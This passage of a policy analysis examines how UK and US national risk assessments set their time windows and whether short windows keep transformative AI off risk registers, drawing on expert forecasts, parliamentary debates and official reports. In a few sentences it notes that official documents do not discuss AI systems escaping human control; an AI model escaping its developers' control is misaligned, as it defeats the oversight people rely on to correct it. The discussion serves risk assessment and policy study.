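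Counting only whether an event happens at least once, as the UK does, can also change how risks rank. For example, an accident with a 10% annual chance that kills 100 people ranks above a disaster with a 0.1% annual chance that kills 5,000 over one year, with 10 expected deaths against 5. Over fifty years, the accident is almost certain to happen at least once. Multiplying each event's chance of happening at least once by its death toll gives about 100 for the accident and 244 for the disaster, so the disaster ranks first. If the assessor counted every accident, the accident's total would be 500 and it would still rank first. This effect is small over two or five years for the rare events in a national register.

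Discounting does little to offset rapid growth. At a discount rate of 3% a year, harm in the tenth year still counts for about three-quarters of its full weight. In the doubling example, the annual chance in that year is 512 times what it was in the first.

### Extreme risks over a single year

Boyd and Wilson also looked at global catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival, which national assessments mostly leave out. They used cautious assumptions and counted only people alive today. Even over a one-year window, several of these risks appeared to have more expected deaths than any risk that national assessments commonly include.

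An unlikely event can still have a high expected toll if it would kill enough people. In a country of 60 million, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an event that kills everyone amounts to 6,000 expected deaths a year. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that such probabilities are very uncertain, but even if this one were ten times too high, the expected toll would still be 600 deaths a year.

If extreme risks already rank near the top over one year, a short window alone can't explain why a government leaves them out. The government may exclude very unlikely events on principle, or its method may have no good way to record such a large impact.

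A risk with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year gets a likelihood score of 1 whether the window is two, five or ten years. The window would have to be about twenty years long for the likelihood to reach the 0.2% needed for a score of 2. The impact scale also has a maximum, so a disaster that kills thousands and one that kills everybody can both get the highest score. Among Boyd and Wilson's hypothetical risks, two that sat close together in the high-priority corner of a matrix differed twentyfold in expected deaths.

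A longer window would raise the likelihood score more for a moderately severe AI risk that is growing quickly. The score for such a risk can go from 2 to 5, as in the doubling example.

### How experts rate AI over two years and ten

Surveys give a rough idea of whether people see AI as a growing risk. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 1,302 people from business, academia, government and other organisations rated the severity of 33 global risks in August and September 2025. They scored each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten.

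"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise in rank of any risk. Its average severity rose from 3.50 to 5.28. Nearly all the other risks also got higher ratings over ten years, so AI's change in rank depends on how much more its rating rose than theirs. Biodiversity loss had the largest increase in severity, but it already ranked higher over two years and could rise fewer places.

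These ratings cannot go into the formula because respondents judged the "likely impact" of each risk, not its probability. The wording was also ambiguous. One person might have rated how bad the harm would be if it happened, while another might have given a lower rating because the harm was unlikely. A rise from 3.50 to 5.28 therefore cannot be converted into a precise change in annual probability.

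Harm from AI may have ranked low over two years because respondents thought of it as relatively distant, or because they counted it under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation, according to the World Economic Forum. The second explanation deserves some weight because AI contributes to both misinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th. An expert who was very worried about AI-written propaganda could have given misinformation a 7 and AI a 3.

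The same survey also asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, with 4% of respondents choosing it, so it ranked far higher for a single year than for two. This probably reflects the type of question more than the period. When everybody has only one vote, around fifty people with a strong conviction can lift a risk into the top ten, whereas an average of all the ratings would dilute their concern.

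Business leaders in some countries also see AI as a near-term problem. In a separate Forum survey, more than 11,000 executives named the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in twenty.

The gap between the two periods has also persisted. The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked AI 29th over two years and 6th over ten. If experts expected harm to grow steadily and saw it arriving on schedule, AI's two-year rank should have risen by 2026, but it fell one place. Other risks may have risen faster, since trade conflict and economic worries were both growing. Respondents may also keep postponing the danger, so that it is always some years away. The answers for the 2026 edition were collected before the rapid improvement in models that began late in 2025, and the next edition may show whether that changed respondents'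 minds.

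## Do short windows exclude transformative AI by construction?

The experts in the World Economic Forum's survey ranked AI near the bottom of their list of risks over two years and near the top over ten. A government that shared their view and looked only two years ahead would have little reason to prepare for AI. Some critics see a general fault here, and their argument has three steps:

1. A national risk assessment scores only events that could plausibly happen within its window.
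2. Experts expect transformative AI to arrive after the window closes.
3. Therefore no assessment ever scores transformative AI, however severe its consequences would be.

*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, comes close to this position. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote it with Toby Ord and Angus Mercer when the NSRA looked two years ahead. They cited a parliamentary committee's complaint that the assessment neglected risks with "a low likelihood of occurring within the next two years", and asked the government to extend the window well beyond two years. The NSRA has since moved to a five-year window for non-malicious risks.

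The word "ever" in the conclusion is too strong, because the window moves forward with every edition. If transformative AI were to arrive in 2040, a five-year window would reach it in 2035. The exclusion would be permanent only if experts kept pushing their forecasts back by a year every year. A short window does guarantee a late warning, which matters more the longer preparations take.

The argument also has a gap, because its first premise concerns what could happen within the window and its second concerns what experts expect. Disease X scores 4 for likelihood because a 5% chance is enough for a 4, even though officials don't think it is more likely than not within five years. Similarly, an expert whose best guess for transformative AI is 2050 may still give it a fair chance of arriving by 2031.

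Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects, as high as one in six over the next hundred years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.4% over two years and 0.9% over five. Both figures score 2, so lengthening the window from two years to five would not change the score.

The argument needs a stronger second premise, namely that the chance of transformative AI within the window is close to zero.

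### The paper that stopped at 2025

The UK government has openly limited the time horizon of at least one AI assessment. Its *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, covers AI systems that create text, images and other content. It draws on intelligence assessments and published research, and uses fixed terms for probability, with "unlikely" meaning a 25–35% chance.

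The officials gave three reasons for stopping at 2025: the "rapid pace of technological progress", the lack of an agreed way to test AI models against one another, and the wide range of things the technology can do. These made the security implications hard to assess, so the officials kept to the key risks and "imposed a limited time horizon to 2025". Their overview of the risks covers the next 18 months, which end in April 2025 if counted from October 2023.

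The paper does not cover military uses. It describes a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that generative AI would speed up work on quantum computing, new materials, telecommunications and biotechnology by 2025, but it places the resulting increase in risk later and does not discuss it further. It mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, in only half a sentence, which notes that experts disagree on whether generative AI is a step towards it. The paper contains no AGI scenario and no estimate of AGI's likelihood or harm. It also does not discuss an AI system escaping human control, beyond a remark that unpredictable systems will bring risks nobody has anticipated.

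The cut-off was not completely strict, since the officials suggested that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. The paper was also an annex, so it did not need to cover the government's whole view of AI.

This is the clearest case of a short window keeping advanced AI out of an assessment, but it doesn't fit the critics' second premise. The officials stopped at 2025 because they found the subject hard to assess, and they would have had the same difficulty with any period. They never argued that AGI would arrive after 2025.

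The officials' first reason for a short window was that rapid progress makes distant forecasts less reliable, but rapid progress also brings distant developments closer. The officials noted that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations" and warned of technological surprise. If experts have underestimated the pace of progress before, that is a reason to consider developments they place just beyond the cut-off.

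### How much of each forecast falls inside the window

Most forecasters ask when AI systems will reach some level of ability, which is easier to define, rather than when AI will have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Those effects might come soon after AI reaches that level, or decades later.

One of the more cautious recent forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To meet the demanding definition of AGI used, a commercially available system has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical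 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

If this happens at all, the median expert gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2039 and an even chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. In a 2026 snapshot, their median date for the announcement of the first general AI system was November 2030. They gave a 25% chance that it would come before late March 2028 and a 75% chance that it would come before the end of October 2036.

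The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has even shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

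The safety research group Redwood Research is less confident. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%.

The table shows how much of each forecast falls within windows that start in December 2026. The LEAP figures assume that the 20% is spread evenly over the thirteen years to 2039, and the Metaculus figures interpolate between the published dates, so both are rough.

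| Forecast | Event | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system announced | 32% | 55% | 75% |
| Redwood Research | AI research fully automated | just under 30% | no figure | no figure |
| AI Futures Project | All white-collar work automatable | at least 35–65% | higher | higher |

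On the UK's scale, the Metaculus forecast would score 5 over either official window. Even the LEAP forecast would score 3 over two years and 4 over five, the same as disease X. If AGI timing follows any of these forecasts, the length of the window cannot explain why the register has no entry for AGI.

The UK's 2022 assessment looked five years ahead for non-malicious risks, so its window ran into 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher. If that forecast proves right, the window was long enough to include it, but officials lacked a reason to think it likely, and experts did not give them one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence.

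Many people reject the shortest forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. A system that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that takes years to collect, and METR's evidence doesn't show how long that would take. This objection seems right, and it weakens the 35–65% forecast more than the forecast for an AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of the AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The disagreement hardly affects the score on the UK's scale, because any probability above 25% gets a 5.

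### Capable AI, a changed society and an emergency

The second premise is better supported when applied to society itself. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but a small decline in the share of people in the labour force and annual growth of only 2.5%, which is too slow for another industrial revolution.

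The LEAP experts expected much larger effects by 2040. They used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI would match a "technology of the century" such as electricity by then, and another 35% chance that it would match or exceed agriculture. The industrial revolution belongs somewhere around the boundary between these two levels, so on their view the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is between 35% and 70%. Most of that change could easily fall outside a five-year window.

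But a risk register scores emergencies, and AI could cause one before it transforms society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, there is a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. The overall chance by 2031 is therefore roughly 15%, which scores 4. The forecast covers the whole world, so the chance for Britain is lower, but even if only one in five of these events affected Britain, the score would be 3.

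The panel also considered a far worse catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. On the UK's likelihood scale, the lower figure scores 1 and the higher just reaches 3. The scale can therefore score even this event within a five-year window. The event would get the maximum impact score, and its low likelihood score would reflect what the experts believe about the near future.

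So the argument that short windows exclude transformative AI holds only for a slow transformation that nobody expects within five years. Forecasters give highly capable AI, and the emergencies it could cause, probabilities high enough for a five-year assessment to record.

### What else keeps advanced AI off the register

The removal of "highly unlikely" variants may explain why an AI catastrophe is left out. On the probability scale in the 2023 paper, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. Applying that to whole risks would delete most of the register, so the Cabinet Office presumably means variants that are improbable compared with other variants of the same risk. An AI catastrophe fits that description. The LEAP experts put the probability of major AI harm by 2031 at about 15%, whereas the figure for a global catastrophe by 2030 is at most 1%. An official writing a reasonable worst-case scenario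 for an AI failure would probably choose a serious power grid accident and discard the catastrophe. A longer window wouldn't help much, because a catastrophe would still account for a small fraction of the probability of major harm. The panel's figures for 2050 are 62% for major harm and between 1% and 5% for catastrophe.

The demand for evidence is a different obstacle. Departments have no accident record from which to model an AI system escaping its developers' control, and the method for scoring attacks fits this risk badly because it starts from an attacker's intent. Expert analysis also counts as evidence, so the risk is not strictly excluded. But even Disease X, an unknown pathogen, has centuries of epidemics as precedent, and a department without such a history would find it easier to leave the entry out. Looking further ahead makes this problem worse because there is less evidence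 to use.

Classing AI as a chronic risk also excludes it from the register, before anyone considers how soon it might cause harm. The Cabinet Office's reason is that governments usually deal with chronic risks by changing policy. Its examples for AI in 2023 were misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which requires an emergency response. A register with a fifty-year window would still omit AI on this ground and leave it to the separate Chronic Risks Analysis. In the UK, this classification probably decides whether AI is included. A department could already write an acute AI scenario and score it over five years, and a longer window would not require it to do so.

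### When preparation takes longer than the window

The critics have a better argument based on lead time. If a safeguard takes longer to build than the window lasts, it won't be ready in time if work starts only when the danger enters the window. A low score for the next five years can be accurate and still lead a government to wait when it should start building.

Suppose a safeguard takes five years to put in place, perhaps because it requires secure laboratories and several hundred trained inspectors, and that a particular AI emergency cannot happen in the next five years but has a 10% chance of happening each year from Year 6. Suppose too that the government starts work on the safeguard as soon as an assessment gives the emergency a score of 4 or more. These numbers are invented. The first three rows of the table assume that the government carries out and immediately publishes a new assessment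 at the start of every year.

| Assessment | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance of the emergency before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year window | Start of Year 1 | End of Year 5 | 0% |
| Five-year window | Start of Year 2 | End of Year 6 | 10% |
| Two-year window | Start of Year 5 | End of Year 9 | 34% |
| Five-year window, assessed every 18 months and published a year later | Middle of Year 3 | Middle of Year 8 | 23% |

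In Year 1, assessors using a five-year window would correctly report a likelihood of zero. But the government would have to start preparing in Year 1 to be ready before the danger begins.

The bottom row is closer to the UK's practice. Officials assess the risk at the start of Year 1 and find nothing. They assess it again 18 months later, when the window covers the first dangerous years, and publish a year after that. The slow schedule more than doubles the chance of an emergency before the safeguard is ready, even though the window is the same.

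To be sure of seeing a danger in time, a government needs

assessment window ≥ lead time + revision cycle + publication delay

Here that means 5 + 1.5 + 1, or 7.5 years. With the UK's two-year window for malicious risks and the same delays, readers of the public register might not see a warning until six months after an attack became possible. Officials with access to the continuously revised NSRA should find out sooner.

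Many AI safeguards take much less than five years to put in place. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An order like this requires building very little, but it does need legal powers and officials who are willing to use them. The LEAP experts gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a one-in-four chance that none would have done so by 2034. The June directive didn't count because it came after release. If the experts are right, reaching political agreement may take longer than carrying out the measure.

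The lead-time argument supports cheap early steps, such as drafting legislation or finding a site for a laboratory, more strongly than it supports building everything at once. These steps shorten the remaining lead time, and officials can abandon them if the danger recedes. Most imaginable emergencies never happen, and a government that fully prepared for all of them would waste a great deal of money.

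A safeguard that takes five years to develop would, if begun now, be ready at the end of 2031. Metaculus users think general AI is slightly more likely than not to exist by then. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A risk register that followed this advice would pair slow safeguards with faster, cruder ones that a government could use in the meantime.

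### The case for looking only a few years ahead

Defenders of short windows can point first to the poor record of long-range technology forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. Wording also matters, since researchers gave substantially different answers when asked instead about the full automation of jobs.

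Forecasts that are updated more often are no steadier. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in early 2025. The median had moved to June 2033 by that autumn, according to a snapshot on the page of a related question by Anthony (2020), and it returned to 2030 in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they had to explain a speed-up that had a chance of under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

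Some of the numbers are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described a LEAP result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic objected that panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later judge "rapid" to be the best description, not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording. An official who copied the original figure into a risk register would have recorded a likelihood that the experts hadn't estimated.

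The critics can reply that a five-point scale doesn't need precise dates. Over a five-year window, the Metaculus forecast implied a chance of about 50% in early 2025, 36% that autumn and 55% in late 2026, all of which score 5. The disagreement between Metaculus and the LEAP experts is a bigger problem for this reply, but they differ by one point on the scale, less than the difference between Switzerland's two estimates for a solar storm.

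Recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, predicted some of the slowest progress. AI experts were somewhat closer, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. A short window gives little protection against such errors, because an event can fall within the window while assessors still think it is decades away.

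This reply also has a weakness, because the forecasts that underestimated progress were mostly about test scores, mathematics and company revenue. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now were right. Accuracy over one year is also poor evidence of accuracy over the next ten. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on near-term questions.

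A second defence is that vague entries would distract the people who use the register. A local resilience forum already has dozens of risks to consider, with limited staff and money. It can rehearse for a flood, but it's hard to see what it could do about an entry called "transformative AI", and discussing one would take time from planning evacuation routes. This is a good reason to keep vague entries out, but a much weaker reason to exclude a specific event. The LEAP experts most often expected major AI harm to come from cyber attacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A forum can plan for either, since the consequences would include familiar problems such as power cuts. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer would add that extreme risks already lose out to urgent ones, and that governments tend to panic after a crisis and then neglect the subject until the next.

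Finally, a government can also think about the future outside the register. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, took this view in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 5 March. He wrote that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative ...". He cited the National Security Strategy and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and AI systems that act autonomously. Specialists like those at the institute are better placed than an emergency planner to follow the technology, and they can look as far ahead as they like.

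Ministers had been asked, however, what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. Narayan described an approach and the bodies responsible for it, but gave no likelihood, date or scenario. An institute can study a danger for years without any department having to prepare for it, whereas an entry in the NSRA comes with a lead department, a written scenario and outside experts who challenge the score. Ord and his co-authors similarly wanted a chief risk officer because nobody in government was accountable for making sure that departments acted on the risks they owned. Their objection would be weaker if the institute's findings could oblige a department to start planning, but Narayan mentioned no such arrangement.

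## Assessments with longer windows

Some official assessments now look much further ahead than five years. In 2021 a parliamentary committee asked the UK government to assess certain risks over fifteen years. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment covering thirty years, and in 2025 the UK published a separate analysis of long-term risks, which includes an entry on AI. The US assessment and the UK analysis look further ahead than the UK register, but the two governments plan to revise them much less often.

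### A committee asks for fifteen years

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected chamber, set up a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for disasters. The committee heard 85 witnesses, some of whom spoke about AI, and read a restricted version of the NSRA. It published its findings in December 2021 as *Preparing for Extreme Risks*.

At that time the NSRA assessed every risk over a two-year period. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office team that produced it, told the committee that a shorter period allowed a more nuanced account, because officials were less sure how a risk would develop over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

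Some witnesses said that a two-year window left out slow and unlikely dangers. Others worried about how quickly risks change. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warned that an unlikely risk can become likely very quickly. They wanted officials to assess the speed of this change, which they called velocity, alongside the risk itself. Airmic, an association of insurance and risk managers, asked for more frequent updates because companies were comparing themselves with a register that no longer matched their situation.

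A longer window would answer the first complaint and a shorter revision cycle the second. The committee asked for both:

- a five-year window for the NSRA, with officials reassessing every risk annually
- more frequent reassessment of risks with "a high velocity of change"
- an additional fifteen-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks whose timing is unpredictable, and the most significant risks

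AI would have qualified for all of this. The government classes it as a chronic risk, and few risks change faster.

The committee's case study of Covid-19 shows how little a longer window can do by itself. The 2017 register already used a five-year window. It gave emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, a likelihood score of 4 out of 5, which looks reasonable in hindsight. But the scenario behind the score involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By November 2021, Covid-19 had killed more than 166,000 people in the UK. A fifteen-year window could have raised the likelihood score by one point at most, and it would not have changed the scenario's death toll. An AI entry could fail in the same way if it covered a long enough period but described the wrong event.

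### Five years for accidents, two for attacks

In March 2022, the government rejected only two of the committee's recommendations and agreed in principle with the one on the NSRA (Cabinet Office, *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2022). Officials would update the NSRA continuously and assess risks over periods of up to five years "where appropriate". They would keep the two-year window for malicious risks, whose uncertainty "becomes unacceptably high beyond 2 years", and use a separate method for chronic risks. The Cabinet Office did not respond to the proposal for a fifteen-year assessment.

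Uncertainty grows as the window lengthens. In the earlier example, a risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually. Its fifteen-year likelihood is about 3% if the doubling stops after the second year, 17% if it stops after the fifth, and close to 100% if it never stops. But the committee had found that some likelihood estimates, especially for malicious risks, were uncertain by at least a factor of ten even over two years. On the UK's scale, that is about one and a half steps, enough to move a score by one or two points. The Cabinet Office did not say how much uncertainty it would accept, so it is hard to tell why the limit is two years rather than one or four.

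Malicious and non-malicious risks had previously shared a window, and splitting it also made an existing problem worse. Vallance had told the committee that officials calculated likelihood differently for the two groups, which could lead to "a potentially skewed planning and funding system".

The Cabinet Office had also commissioned an outside review of its method in January 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering published the lessons in April 2023 as *Building resilience*. *Building resilience* found that a short window limits the use of foresight techniques and may leave too little time to build substantial safeguards, while a long one can make it unclear who is responsible for acting.

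Long windows make it easier for ministers to pass on responsibility, which is a good argument against them regardless of how good the forecasts are. A minister who hears that something may go wrong within fifteen years can reasonably expect several successors to deal with it, but would find it much harder to pass on a warning about the next two years.

The academy wanted officials to decide when to review each risk based on how sensitive it is to technological and social change, "rather than on a standard time interval". It did not specify a number of years in any of its thirteen recommendations. It also recommended assessing chronic risks through a separate but linked process, and the government eventually did so.

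### "Maybe 20 years ahead"

The House of Lords debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, said that a request for money to prepare for a danger that may not arrive for twenty years would probably get "a dusty answer", because the Chancellor would have to take the money from schools and hospitals that need it now. He added that a power station could already have been easing the cost of living crisis if nobody had rejected it ten years earlier because it would take ten years to start operating.

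Arbuthnot also complained about how officials estimated the likelihood of solar storms. They had once treated a storm like the one in 1859 as a one-in-100-year event, then changed it to one in 200 because there had not been another. He found this an odd approach to probability, and one storm in roughly 150 years fits either figure about equally well. Over a two-year window, the change would lower the likelihood score from 3 to 2. Over five years both figures score 3, and over fifteen both score 4. In this case a longer window would have made the dispute irrelevant to the score, though that is partly luck because it depends on where the bands fall.

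Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the committee, wanted to go further than its report. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), he said that two-year likelihoods were not enough for threats that may be rising every year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks. "We need to plan maybe 20 years ahead," he said.

The government had by then agreed to a five-year window for many risks, but not for malicious ones. The change therefore did not apply to the threats Rees was most worried about, which were cyber attacks and engineered pandemics started on purpose.

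Another committee member, Lord Clement-Jones, asked the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, whether the government would look beyond five years. According to Hansard, she agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years". She sympathised with his point, because extreme risks "are not necessarily going to arrive tomorrow", and offered to discuss it with him later. In the same speech she named AI and climate change as chronic risks that need a different type of response from floods or terrorism. Any longer official view of AI would therefore have to come from outside the NSRA's scoring system, and one appeared two and a half years later.

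### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, written by the Cabinet Office with the Government Office for Science, came out on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from plant pests to fraud, under seven themes. One of the risks, end-to-end encryption, had no entry because officials were still reviewing what they called "a rapidly evolving risk".

The government gives the period covered only as "medium to long term". Entries end with a short list of "short-term trajectories" and another of "longer-term uncertainties", and the entry on AI puts no dates on either. None of the risks has a likelihood score. The officials argue that scoring by probability and impact works less well for risks that are systemic and never really end, so they used a different method with three stages:

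1. They gathered published evidence on each risk and had other departments and academics challenge it.
2. They used existing government scenarios, or held workshops where none existed, to work out how the risk might develop.
3. They mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

Officials can use the map to look for risks that are worth tackling because they worsen many others. The weakening of international institutions directly affects the most other risks and vulnerabilities. The officials do not single out AI as one of the most connected risks. Counting links is limited, however, because it gives every link the same weight. The entry on AI has one link to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, since frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons", and another to fraud. A successful biological attack could do far more damage than a large increase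 in fraud.

The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers several harms that would never fit on an emergency register, including biased decisions, lower tax revenue as jobs disappear, and the growing power of a few technology companies. It also covers misuse by criminals and hostile states. Its short-term forecast is more AI-made disinformation and easier access to AI for unsophisticated attackers. Its longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether countries will enter an AI arms race.

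This is a fairly cautious list for a document meant to look further ahead than the register. The entry mentions "transformative economic impacts", but as a benefit that AI is likely to bring through higher productivity. It has no scenario in which AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, and it does not discuss AI systems escaping human control. Although the officials did not have to keep to the five-year window or assign a probability, they still wrote mostly about problems already familiar in 2025. This supports the earlier conclusion that the length of the window is not the main reason official assessments leave out advanced AI.

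Leaving out the scores was reasonable, since nobody could have given a defensible probability for an AI arms race by 2040. But planners also need to know roughly when a danger might arrive, and a list of undated uncertainties gives them little help with that.

The document does set out specific long-term windows, in an exercise for readers to carry out. A company or charity picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. In the example provided, AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms struggle to hire people who can defend against it. Participants then consider the consequences after two to three years, three to five years and five to twenty years, and decide what to change. A firm that does this in December 2026 can use what it knows about AI at that time, so the exercise is less likely to become outdated than the entry on AI.

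It is also unclear who has to act on the entry. Each risk in the NSRA has a lead department that must score it and plan for it. The Chronic Risks Analysis gives examples of useful measures, such as the work of the AI Security Institute, but warns that its examples "may not represent current government policy". The engineers had associated this loss of responsibility with long windows.

### Old evidence in a forward-looking document

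The AI entry was out of date when it appeared. Under "Current evidence", the officials wrote that AI systems can generate content, pass exams and create images from text, citing a government paper from 2023. They left out AI agents, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete about an hour of skilled work by itself, had been available for five months by July 2025. Most of the other evidence on AI's abilities and risks also dates from 2023 or earlier, but the policy references are newer.

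Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the document, wrote that each of the risks is evolving "every hour, every day". He called the analysis a snapshot and promised a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until summer 2029. If the government takes that long, the revision cycle will be four years, and the 2023 description of what AI can do will be about six years old when officials replace it. Even if task length doubled only every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years.

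A four-year cycle is sensible for most of the other entries. The age structure of the British population in 2029 is already largely predictable, and a 2025 account of soil pollution or antimicrobial resistance should still be broadly right then. AI is on the same timetable because the government put it in the same category.

The Lords committee had wanted AI-like risks to get a fifteen-year assessment and reassessment more than once a year. In the Chronic Risks Analysis AI has no stated window at all, and its entry may be revised once a Parliament. (The acute risks that AI can worsen, such as cyber attacks, do better, because they belong to the continuously updated NSRA.)

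### Thirty years in American law

The US Congress chose a far longer window than anyone in the British debate had asked for. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation worldwide, or end it. The Secretary of Homeland Security must work with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to give Congress expert estimates of the cumulative risk "in the next 30 years" (*Title 6, Domestic Security*).

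The same section of the statute, available on the US government website govinfo, required the first report within a year of 23 December 2022 and requires another every ten years after that.

A cumulative figure for thirty years doesn't show when the risk is greatest. Suppose experts give a catastrophe a 10% chance over the whole period. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.35% annually and 1.7% over the first five years, which scores 3 on the UK's scale. The score for those first five years would be 4 if all the risk fell within them, and 1 if it all fell in the last five years of the period. A government would respond very differently to these three cases. Congress partly addressed this problem by also requiring a forecast, with numbers as well as a description, of whether and why the risk will change significantly in the next ten years (text on govinfo).

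*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), carried out at RAND, was the first study under the Act. It summarises what is known about six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND listed these hazards when it announced the study in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline.

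A ten-year gap between reports makes much less sense for AI than for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which will hardly change in a decade, though scientists may learn more about them. The length of task that leading AI models could complete rose to about twelve hours within sixteen months of RAND's announcement. Under the statutory timetable, the next report is due in December 2033, three years after the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system.

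Congress may have anticipated this, because the Act also requires each report to propose ways of assessing these risks "on an ongoing basis". But the reports only have to make proposals, and the one repeat assessment that the Act schedules is ten years away.

The Act also leaves a gap in coverage. An AI emergency that might kill several thousand Americans eight years from now is too distant for the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which looked three to five years ahead, and too small to count as a global catastrophe. The UK has a similar gap because its risk register stops at five years and its analysis of chronic risks doesn't include likelihoods.

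### Why a longer window does not keep an assessment current

A longer window lets assessors include dangers that would fall beyond the end of a shorter one, but it doesn't help with dangers for which the evidence appears only after they have finished.

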